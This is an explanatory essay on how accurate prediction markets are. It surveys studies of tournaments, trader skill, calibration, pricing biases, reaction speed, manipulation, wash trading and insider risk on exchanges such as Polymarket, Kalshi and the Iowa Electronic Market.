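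Real money may help markets more than the tournament could show. For *How accurate are forecasts on geopolitical events from human collectives?*, Strijbis, Bucher and Volpi ran an LMSR market on geopolitical events in 2023 and 2024. About 300 people took part in each of three rounds. Each participant received €10 to trade with, and the best trader won almost €198. The researchers compared the market's prices on about 25 forecasts with those from Good Judgment Open and Metaculus, two public forecasting sites that weight forecasters by their record. On the ordinary 0-to-1 scale, the market's Brier score was 0.046 and the forecasting sites' was 0.073.

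Nearly 90% of that gap comes from six forecasts about Argentina's 2023 presidential election. Without them, the scores are 0.018 and 0.022. Strijbis and colleagues warn that the sample is small, that some outcomes are related, and that the questions' wording and deadlines did not always match.

Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* found that superforecasters, an elite group, forecast central bank decisions better than Polymarket on days when both had forecasts. Good Judgment sells its forecasters' work, so it has an interest in the result, and central bank decisions are a narrow subject.

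Markets did better against financial analysts. In City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, a co-author of a study of company earnings reported that markets correctly forecast 78% of outcomes one day before the announcement, compared with 62% for analysts. But traders can read the analysts' forecasts and add any later news, so the two groups were not equally informed.

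### Larger crowds and different traders

Two papers in the International Journal of Forecasting's 2019 special issue seem to contradict the case for small, elite crowds. In *Explaining variance in the accuracy of prediction markets*, Strijbis and Arnesen (2019) studied a real-money LMSR market on 65 Swiss popular votes. Its accuracy depended mainly on how the organisers set it up, and the mix of traders hardly mattered. Vaughan Williams and colleagues took this to mean that organisers needn't worry much about who trades.

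"Composition" here means differences between the groups that traded on the Swiss votes. Atanasov and colleagues made a much bigger change by replacing a whole crowd with people from the top 2%. If the Swiss groups were about equally skilled, composition would appear unimportant even if skill mattered a great deal. The LMSR's lead over the double auction is also consistent with set-up being important.

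Brown and Yang (2018), in *The Wisdom of Large and Small Crowds*, studied whether a crowd's size affects how well it predicts. The Queen's Club tennis tournament, held in London every June, clashes with the football World Cup or European Championship in even-numbered years. Football draws bettors away from tennis for reasons unrelated to how hard the tennis is to predict. Brown and Yang used more than 13 million Betfair prices from 271 matches between 2008 and 2013.

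In the football years, trades before matches were about 18% less frequent, but their average size barely changed. The average gap between the price and the outcome rose from 0.331 to 0.373 before matches, and from 0.298 to 0.345 during play. Brown and Yang also found that, before matches, a randomly chosen winner had a higher predicted chance than a randomly chosen loser 89% of the time in years without football and 80% of the time in years with it.

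The 13 million prices come from only six tournaments, three in years with football and three in years without. Closely fought matches also produce larger errors however good the market is. A perfectly calibrated market has an average error of about 0.33 when every favourite has a 79% chance, and 0.375 when every favourite has a 75% chance. That gap is roughly the one Brown and Yang found. They checked that players' rankings were similar in both kinds of year, but rankings are only a rough guide to how close a match will be. In the years without football, favourites also won more often than their prices implied, which lowered the errors.

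Even if the effect is real, it concerns a different kind of "size". The extra tennis bettors joined a market that skilled bettors could also use. They may have brought information, or they may have given others more money to win and so a reason to study the players. Brown and Yang could not tell which. The tournament's larger crowd had fewer proven forecasters because the project had moved them elsewhere. Both results are consistent with the idea that casual traders could improve a market that keeps its experts.

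A surge of inexperienced traders can also make prices less efficient for a while. Vaughan Williams and colleagues describe a study in the same issue, by Brown, Reade and Vaughan Williams, of trading on Intrade during the 2012 US presidential campaign. Trading increased just after the release of an opinion poll, but much of it came from inexperienced traders. Prices became less efficient, then recovered over the following hours as experienced traders returned.

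### Who sets the price on large exchanges

Open exchanges may give the most influence to a small group that nobody selected. Crane and Strumpf found that Kalshi traders with more than 5,000 election trades were 0.2% of users but accounted for 78.7% of the money traded. These traders gained 1.5 cents per dollar traded, while people who traded only once lost 56 cents. The trades that moved prices most came from the traders whose positions proved most accurate on average.

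*Prediction Market Accuracy: Crowd Wisdom or Informed Minority?* (2026), by Roberto Gómez-Cram, Yunhan Guo, Theis Ingerslev Jensen and Howard Kung, makes a similar argument about Polymarket. The study covers 1.72 million accounts and about $13.76 billion in trading from 2023 to 2025. As The Jerusalem Post reported, about 3% of traders account for most of the process by which prices absorb information. These traders tend to react first to news and push prices towards the correct outcome.

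LeCompte reports in *Wisdom of a Few?* that the researchers compared actual trades with hypothetical ones in random directions to separate skill from luck. They classed 3.1% of accounts as skilled, and 44% of those still qualified on data not used to select them, far more than luck would produce. High earnings were a poor sign of skill, as only 12% of the top earners qualified, according to ForkLog's *Researchers Question the 'Wisdom of Crowds' on Polymarket*.

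Other work on Polymarket suggests that profit should not be equated with good forecasting. Akey, Grégoire and colleagues examined 588 million trades and found that the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of all profits. These winners tended to post offers and wait for others to accept them. The winners' results persisted modestly from month to month, but the researchers caution that this may reflect which accounts remained in the sample.

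Joshua Della Vedova found that retail traders picked winners 51.3% of the time and still lost money, while automated traders were right about half the time and earned $133 million (abstract in Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*). Profit depends on the price paid as well as on picking winners. Someone who pays 53 cents on average for contracts that win 51.3% of the time loses an average of 1.7 cents per contract.

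The skilled minority on Polymarket and the tournament's elite are each about 2% or 3% of participants, but they qualified in different ways. The tournament's poll forecasters qualified by giving accurate probabilities, while a Polymarket account can qualify by trading early and at good prices. The Polymarket figures also don't show that the exchange would be as accurate without the other 97%, whose losses help to pay the skilled traders.

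### Meetings and company markets

Organisations often have only a few people to consult, and Andreas Graefe and J. Scott Armstrong tested markets under these conditions in a 2011 paper in the International Journal of Forecasting. They divided 227 participants into small groups, 11 for each of four methods, and asked for percentage answers to ten factual questions. Some groups held an ordinary meeting. In nominal groups, people made estimates alone, discussed them and then estimated again. Delphi groups exchanged anonymous estimates and comments by computer before revising their answers. The remaining groups traded in a prediction market.

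Overall, the four methods did not differ significantly in accuracy. Delphi was more accurate than meetings on two questions and as accurate on the other eight. Markets were less accurate than meetings on three questions and more accurate on none. Participants found markets the hardest method to use and the least satisfying. Markets had little chance to outperform the other methods on this task, because no participant had information that the others lacked.

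Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz (2015) studied internal markets at Google, Ford and a materials company they called Firm X. The markets' forecasts had a mean squared error as much as 25% lower than those of the companies' experts. Google's markets were too optimistic about the company, but biases generally shrank over time, and experienced traders tended to bet against these biases. The study compared the markets with the companies' existing forecasts, so it doesn't show whether a prediction poll of the same employees would have done as well.

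Companies also have to consider legal risk, besides accuracy. Atanasov and colleagues cite Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, who said that one of Google's prediction market projects ended largely because anyone who saw the prices might become an insider under securities rules. A small elite crowd, or a poll that keeps its running forecast private, reduces that risk.

### Language models against market prices

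Researchers now put the same questions to AI language models. *Whether Is Not When* (2026), a study of Polymarket prices, mentions benchmarks that compare models' forecasts with outcomes and market prices, and others that measure the returns from simulated trades. The questions need to be about events after the model was trained, since its training data may otherwise contain the answers. A model that can see a market price of 70% can copy it and score exactly as well as the market, but it would make no profit by trading at that price. Simulated trading is therefore a better test of whether a model's forecasts add information to the market price, although the simulation can overstate the profit if it ignores how a real order would move the price.

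## How far can a market price be trusted?

Anyone who uses a market price to make plans or judge other forecasters needs to know when it tends to be wrong. Some researchers regard the errors as small, temporary or easy to correct, while others find them systematic enough for traders to profit from. Both can be right, because a stable bias is easier both to exploit and to correct.

### Prices that are too extreme or too cautious

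Berg and Rietz (2019), in *Longshots, overconfidence and efficiency on the Iowa Electronic Market*, compared winner-take-all prices with how often the events happened. The prices were well calibrated shortly before the outcome, but at intermediate horizons they were sometimes too extreme. Contracts with very high prices paid off less often than the prices implied, and those with very low prices paid off more often.

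The pattern fits a theory of overconfident traders. At first traders have little information, and prices show no bias. Then news arrives and traders overreact. Suppose a good report justifies a price of 85 cents but enthusiastic buyers push it to 92. Later evidence pulls the price back, and the excess is gone by the end.

The opposite pattern is the **favourite-longshot bias**, in which contracts on unlikely outcomes cost too much and those on likely outcomes too little. Andrew Grant, David Johnstone and Oh Kang Kwon showed in the 2019 special issue that it can arise even when traders judge the odds correctly. As Vaughan Williams and colleagues summarise the argument, risk-averse traders demand a higher expected return when the payoff's variance is large relative to its average. For a contract that pays $1 or nothing, the ratio of variance to average equals the chance of losing.

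Suppose a contract has a 10% chance of paying $1, and traders demand an expected return equal to half their chance of losing. A buyer has a 90% chance of losing, so demands a 45% return and offers at most 6.9 cents. Someone betting against the event has only a 10% chance of losing, so demands 5% and will pay up to 85.7 cents for the opposite contract, which is equivalent to selling the original contract at 14.3 cents. The midpoint of the two prices is 10.6 cents, slightly above the true value of 10 cents.

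In this example the bias is small. Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, also expected normal levels of risk aversion to have little effect. But the bias does occur on Kalshi, a large modern exchange. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2025), in *Makers and Takers*, found that Kalshi's prices were fairly accurate, and more so as markets neared their close, but still had a systematic favourite-longshot bias.

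A correction that works on one exchange can therefore reduce accuracy on another. Rothschild's formula for Intrade turned a price of 85 cents into a probability of about 96%. The same formula would increase the error in an Iowa price that was already too extreme.

One paper in the 2019 issue found that the weather affected the accuracy of horse-race betting prices, even after allowing for its effect on the horses and jockeys. Correcting the prices for the weather improved the forecasts enough to have substantial economic value. Another paper used data from 650 markets to train models that flag which market forecasts are likely to fail.

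Emotion is harder to correct for. Karimi Motahhar, Gruca and Tavakoli (2025), in *Emotions and the status quo*, studied Media Predict, a commercial market that asked traders to justify each trade in writing. In markets on the 2012 US presidential election and the 2015 UK general election, people who bought contracts on the challenger wrote more negative justifications. This is evidence that emotion accompanies trades, but not that it distorts prices, since even an unemotional argument for changing the government would consist largely of negative points about the current one.

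### Calibration across a million forecasts

In October 2026, the journal PNAS published a much broader test by Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues. They examined about one million resolved questions from Polymarket, Kalshi, the play-money market Manifold and the forecasting site Metaculus, covering twelve subject areas and horizons from hours to years. Overall, events given a probability of p% happened about p% of the time. Tabarrok (2026) welcomed the result in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*.

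The preprint, *The knowability of the future*, suggested that the future may be "statistically knowable" earlier and more broadly than people assume. The published summary makes a more cautious claim and reports systematic over- and underestimation in some "highly consequential areas".

Calibration errors can cancel out in an average. If events priced at 80 cents happen 90% of the time in one subject and 70% in another, an equal mix of the two looks perfectly calibrated. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, examined 292 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket and found that calibration varied systematically, including by subject.

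Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, objected that a well-calibrated market isn't necessarily informative, since a market that gave every sports team a 50% chance of winning would be well calibrated. A market that gave one team in each game a 100% chance and was wrong 1% of the time would be slightly miscalibrated, but its Brier score would be 0.01, which is better than the 0.25 from 50% forecasts.

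The Brier score can be split into three parts to make the difference visible:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate more frequent events from less frequent ones. Uncertainty depends only on how common the events are. The 50% market has no calibration error and no resolution. Decker found that markets usually had better Brier scores than the alternative forecasts, except when the alternative was another betting market.

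How much a market price adds depends on how good the other available forecasts are. Crosier (2026), in *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature*, compared five years of Kalshi prices for seven American cities with public weather forecasts. After the first hour of trading, the market's root-mean-square error was about 10% lower than that of the best single public forecast, and the market did better in six of the seven cities. But Dudley and Magdaleno (2026), in *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting*, found that markets predicted infectious disease less accurately than simple baselines did. They note that traders choose to take part and typically have no training in epidemiology.

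### Money locked up for years

A contract that settles in five years can tie up a trader's money until then. If a savings account pays 5% a year, 80 cents grows to $1.02 in five years. A trader who intends to hold the contract to the end and cares only about profit would therefore pay at most 78 cents for it, even if certain of winning $1.

The lost interest also deters the two sides unequally. At a price of 70 cents, buying is worthwhile only for someone who puts the chance above 89%, which is 19 points above the price. Betting against the event costs 30 cents and is worthwhile for anyone who puts the chance below 62%, which is only 8 points below the price. More potential buyers than sellers are likely to stay away, so the price falls towards 50 cents. For unlikely events, prices rise towards 50 cents instead.

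Page and Clemen derived this bias and then looked for it in more than 500,000 transactions from 1,787 Intrade markets, most of which had lasted over a month. To stop a few popular markets from dominating, they drew ten transactions at a time from each group of related markets.

| Price | How often the event happened, all markets | Political markets only |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | 15.3% | 10.9% |
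| 80 cents | 87.4% | 92.8% |

The bias was stronger when more than 100 days remained. In the later half of the markets, a trader who exploited it by buying at prices above 50 cents and selling at prices below would have earned an average return of 9.55%. But the profit vanished for traders who discounted future money at 25% a year. The bias could persist because few people found the profit worth waiting for.

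Page and Clemen's model predicts no trade at extreme prices on distant events, but people did trade at those prices. Page and Clemen suggest that some of them enjoyed gambling or wanted to influence the price. The model also leaves out the possibility of selling early.

An obvious remedy is to pay interest on open positions, which Kalshi began doing in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025. Few long-running markets have settled since then, so *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) simulates the policy with AI language models as traders. The simulated markets lasted either four days or two years, but the traders had the same information in both.

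Without interest payments, the longer horizon added only 0.72 percentage points of pricing bias, compared with the 4.7 to 10.9 points that Maresca takes from the Intrade study. Paying interest removed about 83% of the horizon's effect on accuracy and raised the share of traders' wealth in the long markets from 17% to 62%, not far below the 75% in the short markets.

If the simulation is right, locked-up money explains only a small part of the Intrade bias. However, language models may trade more rationally than people, who can be impatient or want their money back for the next bet. Interest on an exchange also works a little differently from interest in a bank, because a trader who pays $500 for contracts that then halve in price earns interest on only $250.

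The Effective Altruism Forum post *Prediction Markets Are Structurally Inaccurate When Forecasting Democratic Decline* argues that the problem affects serious political questions. Across nine questions about authoritarian rule in the United States, the median market moved by only 3 percentage points while experts' ratings of American democracy fell by 14 points out of 100. This is weak evidence of mispricing, because a rating of democracy today and the probability of a future event are different quantities.

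### Questions that no market can settle

Many questions about AI are even harder to trade on. *Mantic Monday*, a column on the blog Astral Codex Ten, lists whether AI will be misaligned among important questions that are distant, conditional or hard to settle. The extreme case is a contract that pays $1 if AI causes human extinction, because nobody would be left to collect. Even a trader who was certain of extinction would have no financial reason to buy the contract at any price, so a price near zero would not mean that traders thought the risk was low.

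Ezra Karger and co-authors therefore used a tournament without a market, reported in the International Journal of Forecasting in 2025. From June to October 2022, 169 people stated probabilities directly. Some were specialists in particular risks, and the rest were superforecasters. They first worked alone, then discussed their reasons in teams and could revise their answers. For distant questions, the organisers rewarded people for predicting other participants' forecasts, since the true answers would come too late.

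The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The median estimates for an AI catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity within five years were 12% and 2.13%, respectively. Four months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap between the two groups.

These opinions predate the release of ChatGPT, and nobody yet knows which group was closer to the truth. Rewarding people for predicting one another's answers encourages them to consider other views, but it can't correct an error that the whole group shares. Still, the tournament produced numbers and reasons on a question where a market would have produced neither.

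### How quickly prices react

A price can lag behind the facts even on a question that will be settled by morning. Auld and Linton (2019), in *The behaviour of betting and currency markets*, studied the night of the UK's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. Results arrived area by area, and for a few hours almost nothing else affected Betfair's referendum odds or the pound-dollar exchange rate.

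Researchers used public information to forecast the EU referendum result in each area, then updated the probability of a Leave victory as each result came in. According to the County Press, their model would have predicted Leave by 1.30am, while the betting market switched at about 3am and the currency market at about 4am. Someone could apparently have made a profit whatever the outcome by selling the pound and hedging with bets on Betfair.

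The areas' results were correlated. If Leave did better than expected in the first few areas, the polls had probably underestimated it elsewhere too. A later post about the research from CERF, a finance research centre at Cambridge, argues that prices made sense only if a shared national polling error explained about 1% of the variation in the 382 results, an assumption it calls unthinkable.

The researchers built their model when they already knew who had won, and they studied only one night. But the gap of an hour or more between the model and the market is large, and the market was heavily traded, with more than £50 million changing hands on Betfair that night.

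Prices can also become less efficient just after news, as Brown, Reade and Vaughan Williams found on Intrade in the hours after poll releases. The size of a price jump is a poor guide to whether it will last. Nechepurenko describes two jumps in Donald Trump's price on Polymarket in 2024, each of about 11 cents. Four hours later, the price had kept only 2 cents of its rise after the June debate with Joe Biden, but all of its rise after the July assassination attempt. Waiting a few hours after major news is an easy precaution for anyone who doesn't need a forecast immediately.

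### What went wrong in 2016

Markets favoured Remain in the 2016 Brexit referendum and Hillary Clinton in that year's US election. Vaughan Williams and colleagues set out several possible reasons for both failures.

The simplest explanation is that both favourites lost by chance. If each had an independent 80% chance of winning, both would lose 4% of the time. That is unusual, but people discuss these two votes together because both were surprises.

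Another explanation is that the markets' earlier successes had made the price an accepted measure of the race, so traders anchored on it and were slow to respond to new information. Some may also have followed the crowd and pushed the favourite's price even higher. A third possibility is that groups of voters turned out in unusual proportions, which pollsters, pundits and traders all missed. The editors also mention manipulation of the markets and of the information that reached traders.

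The slow reaction on referendum night is evidence of anchoring, because traders stuck to Remain even as contrary results came in. Anchoring doesn't explain the price before the polls closed, when traders had no results to react to. It also doesn't help explain the American election, where bad luck and a shared polling error remain plausible explanations.

### Pushing a price

The usual argument that prediction markets resist manipulation is that traders can profit by correcting a false price. Suppose an event has a 60% chance and a campaign's supporters push its contract to 75 cents. Anyone who sells at that price can expect to gain 15 cents per contract. In a 2009 model by Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea, manipulation can even make the price more accurate, because the money a manipulator can expect to lose gives better-informed traders more reason to trade and gather information.

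Page and Clemen describe mixed evidence from before 2010 on whether markets can be manipulated. Several experiments found manipulation difficult, but one study reported successful attempts in a political market. The Iowa market's stake limit and bundles of contracts give it extra protection.

The argument works only if enough traders know that the price is wrong and have the money to bet against it. In the example, a seller puts up 25 cents per contract and loses all of it if the event happens, which it does 60% of the time. A seller who bets only once will therefore probably lose, despite being right about the odds. If the manipulator buys a million contracts, sellers have to risk $250,000 in total and may have to wait months for the result.

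In *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025), Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi made random trades in 817 markets on Manifold and tracked the prices. The effects on prices faded somewhat but were still visible 60 days later. Prices were harder to shift in markets with more traders, more trading and an outside source of probabilities. Manifold uses play money, so traders had less reason to correct the prices than they would on a real-money market such as Polymarket.

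Decker studied Polymarket, using winnings from earlier bets as random variation in how much money traders had to spend. Extra money did not affect prices in the short run, which suggests that other traders absorb ordinary uninformed bets. The result is weaker evidence about what happens when one rich buyer is determined to move a price.

The best-known large buyer of recent years is a French trader known as Théo, who bet more than $30 million on Trump through several Polymarket accounts in 2024. Many observers suspected manipulation. Théo denied any political motive, told the Wall Street Journal that he had commissioned private polls asking people how their neighbours would vote, and made tens of millions of dollars when Trump won. While he was placing the bets, nobody could have known from the prices alone whether he was informed or manipulating the market. Crane and Strumpf found that the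 trades with the most effect on Kalshi's prices came from the more accurate traders. That is reassuring, but it is an average, so it doesn't show whether a particular large trader is well informed.

High trading volume can be misleading. In **wash trading**, someone trades between their own accounts, or with a partner's, to make a market look more active. In *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (2025), Allen Sirolly and co-authors looked for accounts that traded mostly with one another and estimated that wash trades made up about a quarter of Polymarket's volume over three years. The share peaked at nearly 60% in December 2024.

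Wash trades don't necessarily make a price wrong, because the same person is on both sides, but they inflate trading volume and so make a market look harder to move than it is. A better measure than volume is how far an order of a given size shifts the price. Nechepurenko reports that in Polymarket's 2024 presidential market, this shift shrank by more than a factor of ten as the election approached, so the market would have been much easier to manipulate early in the year.

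### Changing the event

Traders can change a market's forecast by moving its price, but people with influence over the event can also change the outcome. The price may then be an accurate forecast of an outcome that the market helped to cause.

A public price can influence people even if nobody plans it. After the June 2024 debate, Polymarket's odds that Biden would withdraw rose from about 19% to roughly 50% by the next day. Nechepurenko doesn't think the market caused the panic among Democrats, but argues that its odds became part of what donors, politicians and journalists were reacting to. There is stronger evidence that prices influence these groups than that they influence ordinary voters.

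Insiders' trades usually make prices more accurate, but they raise a different concern, because an official who can profit from knowing about a strike may also be able to influence its timing. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) reports that longshot bets in military markets won 52% of the time. Longshots should win far less often than that, and the favourite-longshot bias would lower their win rate further. The figure doesn't prove insider trading, since one unexpected attack can make many related bets pay off together.

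Fears of this kind ended a market that DARPA planned in 2003. Members of Congress worried that terrorists could profit from their own attacks. The row led John Poindexter to resign, an outcome Tradesports customers had been betting on.

Managers have a more ordinary version of the same worry, that an employee who has bet on a project being late might work less hard to make sure it is. Suppose the employee holds 50 contracts that pay $1 each if the project is late, and slacking raises the chance of a delay by 20 percentage points. Slacking then raises the expected payout by $10. If hard work brings $15 more than slacking in pay or bonuses, the employee still does better by working. With 200 contracts, slacking raises the expected payout by $40, so the employee does better by slacking.

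*Incentive compatibility in prediction markets* (Di, Dimitrov and He, 2019) analyses a model in which two employees repeatedly choose how hard to work and then trade on whether their project will succeed. If the job rewards hard work more than slacking, by an amount within a suitable range, both employees work hard and report their true beliefs in the market. If the effort of working hard outweighs the reward, they slack, as they would have without the market, but still report honestly.

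The result can fail when the two choices cost the same, because the market may then lead participants to slack off and report dishonestly. The model also assumes that the job rewards effort immediately, but Di and colleagues acknowledge that a manager may take time to notice who isn't working.
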